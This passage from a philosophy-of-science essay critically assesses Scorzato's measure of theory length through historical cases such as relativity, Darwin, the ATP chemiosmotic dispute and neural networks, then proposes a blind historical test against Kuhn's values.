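The postulates that separate special from Galilean relativity are ten words long in each theory. The theories are not empirically equivalent, so Scorzato uses them only to show how to estimate a difference in length. His verdict against the Galilean theory depends on the corrections it would need for fast-moving bodies, but he does not write these out, and they could be quite short. The physicist Hendrik Lorentz kept an absolute space and time but assumed that moving rods shrink and moving clocks slow down, by a factor that fits on one line. In its final form, his theory makes the same predictions as Einstein's. It also assumes a state of absolute rest that no experiment can detect, so it is probably longer, but perhaps only by a sentence or so. Physicists nonetheless agree in preferring Einstein's version, so writing out both theories and counting would be a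 much harder test of the measure than Scorzato's comparison.

Scorzato judges general relativity and a patched version of Newton's theory too close to call until 1919, when astronomers found that the Sun bends starlight, which made the patched theory unambiguously worse. Without the patches, general relativity would seem to have been the better theory already, and the 1919 observation would seem to have changed nothing, because by 1915 Einstein had explained a small drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not account for. Scorzato adds electromagnetism to both theories and gives Newton's side two further assumptions: that the ether, the supposed medium of light, is bound to the Earth, and that some unknown effect causes Mercury's drift. He considers the two theories close before 1919 because the patched theory fitted the data as well as general relativity did, its list of patches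 was short, and Einstein's mathematics was still unfamiliar.

Here he counts patches instead of symbols, and he seems to treat one more patch as decisive, although by his own account a single patch rarely is. It would be easier to believe that the gap became clear over the following decades, and he does say that corrections to Newton's theory grew more cumbersome as evidence accumulated.

Under Scorzato's definition of progress, confirming the existence of gravitational waves would not count as progress unless it eliminated a rival theory. Yet physicists celebrated the first detection, announced in 2016 after he had discussed the case, as a triumph in its own right. He accepts that his definition may miss some progress of this kind, and claims only that whatever it counts as progress is genuine.

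A rule that never trades length for accuracy cannot rank quantum mechanics against classical mechanics, because quantum mechanics is more accurate but has more complicated assumptions. Scorzato agrees, but says that classical mechanics is the wrong comparison for testing whether the rule matches physicists' choices. Quantum mechanics replaced a collection of separate laws that physicists were using by the 1920s: Planck's for the radiation of hot bodies, Einstein's for the electrons that light knocks out of metals, and Bohr's for the atom. Classical mechanics stayed in use wherever quantum effects are too small to detect. Scorzato thinks this is common, and that a famous new theory often replaces a half-forgotten collection of laws rather than its famous predecessor.

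That is a good observation about history, but he gives no estimate of either length. Some of the early laws were very short. Planck's relation between the energy and the frequency of light, E = hν, has four symbols, while quantum mechanics needs a lot of mathematics before it predicts anything. The patchwork becomes longer than quantum mechanics only if one adds a separate correction for everything it got wrong, such as the spectrum of helium. There were many such failures, so the verdict is very likely right, though nobody has shown how many corrections it takes.

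### Darwin, and a city that supposedly does not exist

Scorzato discusses Darwin's theory because critics often suspect that a measure of length works only for mathematical theories. Darwin's principles were that individuals vary, that they struggle to survive, that some variants are fitter, and that offspring inherit traits. None of these was controversial. Scorzato adds the less discussed assumption that all the species Darwin considered have a common ancestor. Together, these assumptions make it probable that similar species live near one another and follow one another in the fossil record, and that different species share features that do nothing for their fitness.

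Lamarck's theory had similar consequences, but it required two new forces, one that made organisms more complex and one that adapted them to their surroundings. Scorzato concludes from these two forces alone that Darwin's theory achieved more with fewer assumptions. But around 1900, four decades after *On the Origin of Species*, many biologists still preferred Lamarckian mechanisms to natural selection. This is hard to explain if scientists favor shorter theories and the two forces made Lamarck's clearly longer. Scorzato could answer that Darwin had no satisfactory account of inheritance, so his list of assumptions was incomplete and hard to compare with Lamarck's.

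The comparison with separate creation is less definite. A theory on which each species was created exactly as naturalists found it would fit perfectly, but stating it requires a complete list of species, and even Linnaeus's catalogue fell far short of one. Creationists could instead have given rules for where and when new species appeared. Darwin challenged them to do so, but nobody did. Scorzato concludes that Darwin's theory improved on a family of theories that many people referred to but no one could formulate. This is a sensible reading of the debate, but the length of those rules can't be measured because nobody wrote them down.

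Scorzato's example furthest from physics is a German joke that the city of Bielefeld does not exist. People who have never been there confirm the theory, and people who say they have are either deceived or part of the plot. Scorzato points out that no evidence can contradict this. He also thinks that calling it unlikely does not help, because the supposed conspiracy is unique and there are no statistics on such things. He objects that the theory needs an extra assumption. Historians assume that people in general lie less than, say, 1 per cent of the time, and the conspiracy theorist must add that people who claim to have lived in Bielefeld always lie about it.

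The theorist can hide the exception by defining "Ξ-people" as everyone except those who claim to have lived in Bielefeld. "Ξ-people lie less than 1 per cent of the time" is then about as short as the ordinary assumption. But to gain from the new word, the theorist has to use it throughout history and the sciences, and every survey would then have to record whether each respondent had lived in Bielefeld. Those records mostly do not exist, just as nobody recorded when the unlabelled emeralds in the drawer were first seen. This reply depends on which records people keep, and a determined theorist could fill in some of the gaps because German towns register their residents. Even without the reply, most people would reject the theory because they can see, without measuring its length, that it is the ordinary view plus an exception.

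### How cells make ATP

Scorzato's most detailed case, analysed in March 2026, is a dispute in biochemistry that ran from 1961 to 1977. Cells store energy in a molecule called ATP. By the end of the 1950s biochemists knew a great deal about respiration, but not how cells use the energy it releases to make ATP in mitochondria, the compartments where respiration takes place.

E. C. Slater proposed the chemical hypothesis in 1953. He argued that respiration produces an energy-rich intermediate compound, which biochemists called X, and that X supplies the energy to form ATP. Cells were known to make ATP this way in glycolysis, the breakdown of sugar, so most biochemists expected somebody to find X. In 1961, Peter Mitchell denied that X existed and proposed the chemiosmotic hypothesis. He argued that respiratory enzymes pump protons across the mitochondrial membrane, and that the protons drive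 another enzyme that makes ATP as they flow back.

Scorzato considers Slater's theory simpler than Mitchell's at first, even though Mitchell's did without an unobserved compound. Slater could borrow almost everything from glycolysis, whereas Mitchell had to assume a new mechanism, including how the difference in protons arises, how large it is and what it does. Nobody could derive these details from more basic laws. Scorzato uses T-shirt sizes to compare the core assumptions, rating Slater's S and Mitchell's M. This would explain why Mitchell's proposal attracted little interest at first.

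Experiments then shifted the balance. In 1966 André Jagendorf and Ernest Uribe showed that chloroplasts, the compartments where plants photosynthesize, make ATP in the dark if an experimenter creates a difference in proton concentration. Mitchell could adapt his pump to cover this, but Slater needed a separate model for chloroplasts. When Mitchell and Jennifer Moyle found that mitochondria eject protons during respiration, Slater's supporters called this a side effect. When ATP production outside the cell failed whenever the membrane was broken, his supporters suggested that the enzymes needed the membrane for mechanical support. Meanwhile, biochemists published at least seventeen claims to have isolated X between 1956 and 1972, and none survived closer inspection. Each careful search that failed required another assumption about why X had not been found.

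Scorzato's estimates of what each side had to assume are as follows:

| What had to be explained | Chemical hypothesis | Chemiosmotic hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| How mitochondria make ATP | S | M |
| ATP from chloroplasts in the dark | M | S |
| Protons leaving mitochondria | S | nothing extra |
| Chemicals that stop ATP production | an extra assumption | an extra assumption |
| The need for an intact membrane | S | nothing extra |
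| The two sides of the membrane differ | S | nothing extra |
| Failed searches for X | several, growing | nothing extra |
| ATP from artificial vesicles (1971 and 1974) | M, plus S | nothing extra |

Experiments on the point in the last row settled the matter. In 1971 Efraim Racker's group put purified enzymes into artificial vesicles, small bubbles of fatty membrane, and the vesicles made ATP. This was the first time the process had run outside intact mitochondria. In 1974 Racker and Walther Stoeckenius replaced the respiratory enzymes with a bacterial protein that pumps protons in light. The illuminated vesicles made ATP, although they contained no respiratory enzyme that could have produced X.

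Small repairs could no longer save the chemical hypothesis. Scorzato argues that the simplest way for its supporters to cover the new results was to adopt Mitchell's whole mechanism. They could still believe in X, but only by assuming that something suppresses the pump in real mitochondria and leaves the work to X. Dropping X was clearly simpler. At this point the T-shirt sizes hardly matter, because Slater's theory now contains Mitchell's and adds to it. (Scorzato also keeps the separate chloroplast model on Slater's side, although a theory that already includes the pump could presumably use it there too.)

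His account also explains why the dispute lasted so long. In the late 1960s biochemists could reasonably differ over how much the failed searches for X should count. Further searches would have required only small corrections to either theory, while a test of Mitchell's pump in isolation could require a large correction to Slater's. But reconstructing the pump was risky, because it might have failed for many reasons unrelated to whether Mitchell was right, so it wasn't worth trying until more evidence for his theory had built up.

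Scorzato's account is weakest for the middle of the dispute. In 1971 Slater published his own comparison of the two hypotheses, which Scorzato reprints, listing eight difficulties for each. Mitchell's theory required a voltage of 370 millivolts across the membrane, which was unprecedented in any natural or artificial membrane. It also did not explain why some of the chemicals that stop ATP production do not conduct protons. Most of the difficulties Slater listed for Mitchell's theory are missing from Scorzato's simplified lists, which already favour Mitchell heavily by the late 1960s. Slater had an interest in the result and may have padded one side. But he was also a leading participant, and his even count shows that the estimate depends a good deal on who draws up the list.

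Biochemists at the time explicitly dismissed the argument that Mitchell's theory was more parsimonious. Scorzato answers that parsimony was inconclusive when they discussed it, and that once it became conclusive, the difference between the theories was so large that they relied on it without noticing. That may be true, but then what scientists say about their reasons cannot count as evidence against his view.

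The philosopher Marcel Weber attributes the outcome to a norm in experimental biology that rebuilding a process from purified parts settles how it works. Scorzato objects that only a few subfields follow this norm, and that it cannot explain why other scientists accepted the result or why it has lasted fifty years. Both accounts place the turning point at Racker's experiments, so this dispute alone cannot show which is right.

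### Deep neural networks

Scorzato applied the measure to machine learning in 2024, but his picture of the field was already dated. His examples are ResNet, an image classifier from 2015, and GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and he concentrates on programs that learn from labelled examples to sort items into two classes. He argues that describing a network's design does not state all its assumptions, because its answers may also depend on details of its training. Since nobody knows which details matter, he counts all the initial parameters and training data, which makes the assumptions enormous. He does not reject networks for this, since there is usually no simpler theory of the same phenomena, but he concludes that their reliability is hard to assess. It is hard to review what they assume or to identify the serious alternatives needed to estimate their errors. To show that a network has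 no trivially short description, he points to images that people cannot tell apart but that the network confidently puts in different classes, so "what the network calls a cat" is not a measurable property. In *Finally, a paper on the philosophy of error analysis in ML*, a reviewer at HLRS, the Stuttgart supercomputing centre, praises his grasp of the technical work but finds this notion of measurability close to circular. The reviewer also regrets that he does not discuss cross-validation, the standard practice of estimating errors on data held back from training, or offer advice for cases where no traditional model exists.

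### How much the agreement proves

The cases fit the measure, and several of the readings are illuminating, especially those of quantum mechanics and ATP, but they are a weak test. One author chose all the cases, knew which theories had won, and decided which rival to compare and which repairs it needed. For quantum mechanics he replaced the obvious rival with a patchwork, and for general relativity he constructed a patched Newtonian theory that made 1919 the turning point. Either choice may be right, but someone with this much freedom could probably fit a somewhat different measure to the same history.

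None of the historical verdicts depends on counting symbols. In the Bielefeld case and at the end of the ATP dispute, one theory contains the other and adds to it, so every positive weighting gives the same verdict. The other verdicts rest on a judgment that one list of assumptions looks longer. The cases therefore support the broad idea that scientists abandon theories that have to be rescued too many times, but they provide very little evidence for or against Scorzato's particular definition.

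The lack of published counterexamples would be stronger evidence if others had searched for them systematically. In 2012 Scorzato wrote that only a systematic historical analysis could settle whether successful unifications usually made theories more concise. In the 2026 study he also grants that prejudice influences some scientific controversies, so he could attribute a counterexample to prejudice.

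### Kuhn's values as a rival explanation

Kuhn's view that scientists weigh several values without a formula can explain the ATP dispute just as easily. In 1961 the chemical hypothesis agreed better with accepted biochemistry. Mitchell's hypothesis had a wider scope once it covered chloroplasts, and it kept leading to new experiments. Biochemists who gave these values different weights would have disagreed throughout the 1960s.

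Scorzato objects that Kuhn's account does not explain why such disputes end and stay ended, or why scientists regard the result as objective. A follower of Kuhn has a good answer, which is that by the mid-1970s Mitchell's theory did better than its rivals on nearly every value, so people who weighted those values very differently could all agree.

Scorzato's better argument is that the other values reduce to accuracy and length. Suppose engineers need a theory of rockets. One candidate adds a single assumption to ordinary physics, and the other is a separate theory that is shorter than ordinary physics. The engineers need ordinary physics for everything else, so the second candidate would require them to assume both theories, and the first gives the shorter total. Agreement with accepted science, which Kuhn treats as a separate value, matters here only because it shortens the total. The same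 reasoning explains why Slater's hypothesis added little length in 1953, since biochemists had already accepted the mechanism it borrowed. Scorzato would count the discoveries a theory promises only once they arrive, as part of its accuracy.

If the reduction works, Scorzato's account is preferable to Kuhn's because it rules out more. It implies that scientists should never settle on a theory that is clearly longer than its rival and no more accurate. With Kuhn's values, one can nearly always find weights that yield whichever theory scientists chose. But Scorzato's account has this advantage only if people estimate the lengths before they know the choice.

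### A blind test

Historians could first choose past disputes by a fixed rule, such as taking every dispute in a standard history of each science, so that nobody can pick only the convenient ones. For each dispute, they would prepare files for several dates, using only what scientists had published by each date. They would replace the names and technical terms, because a reader who recognises mitochondria may already know that Mitchell won.

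One group of readers would agree beforehand on rules for counting symbols and on how large a gap has to be before it counts. They would then write out the assumptions of both theories, add the repairs needed to make them equally accurate, and count the symbols. A second group would score the same theories on Kuhn's values, setting the weights on half of the disputes and applying them to the other half. A third could count only the ad hoc repairs, to show whether measuring length adds anything to that count.

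The informative disputes would be those in which length and Kuhn's values pick different winners. If there were twelve such disputes and scientists had sided with length in ten, chance would be a poor explanation, since a fair coin gives ten or more heads in twelve tosses only about 2 per cent of the time. The measure should also fit when scientists made their choices. Readers should find the lengths too close to call in the ATP file for 1969 but clearly different in the file for 1975. If the 1969 file already showed a clear gap, Scorzato would have to explain why biochemists waited.

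It may be impossible to disguise a famous theory, and the historians who write the files will know how the dispute ended. Researchers could avoid both problems by publishing their estimates while a dispute is still open and then waiting for scientists to agree. For ATP, the wait would have been about sixteen years.
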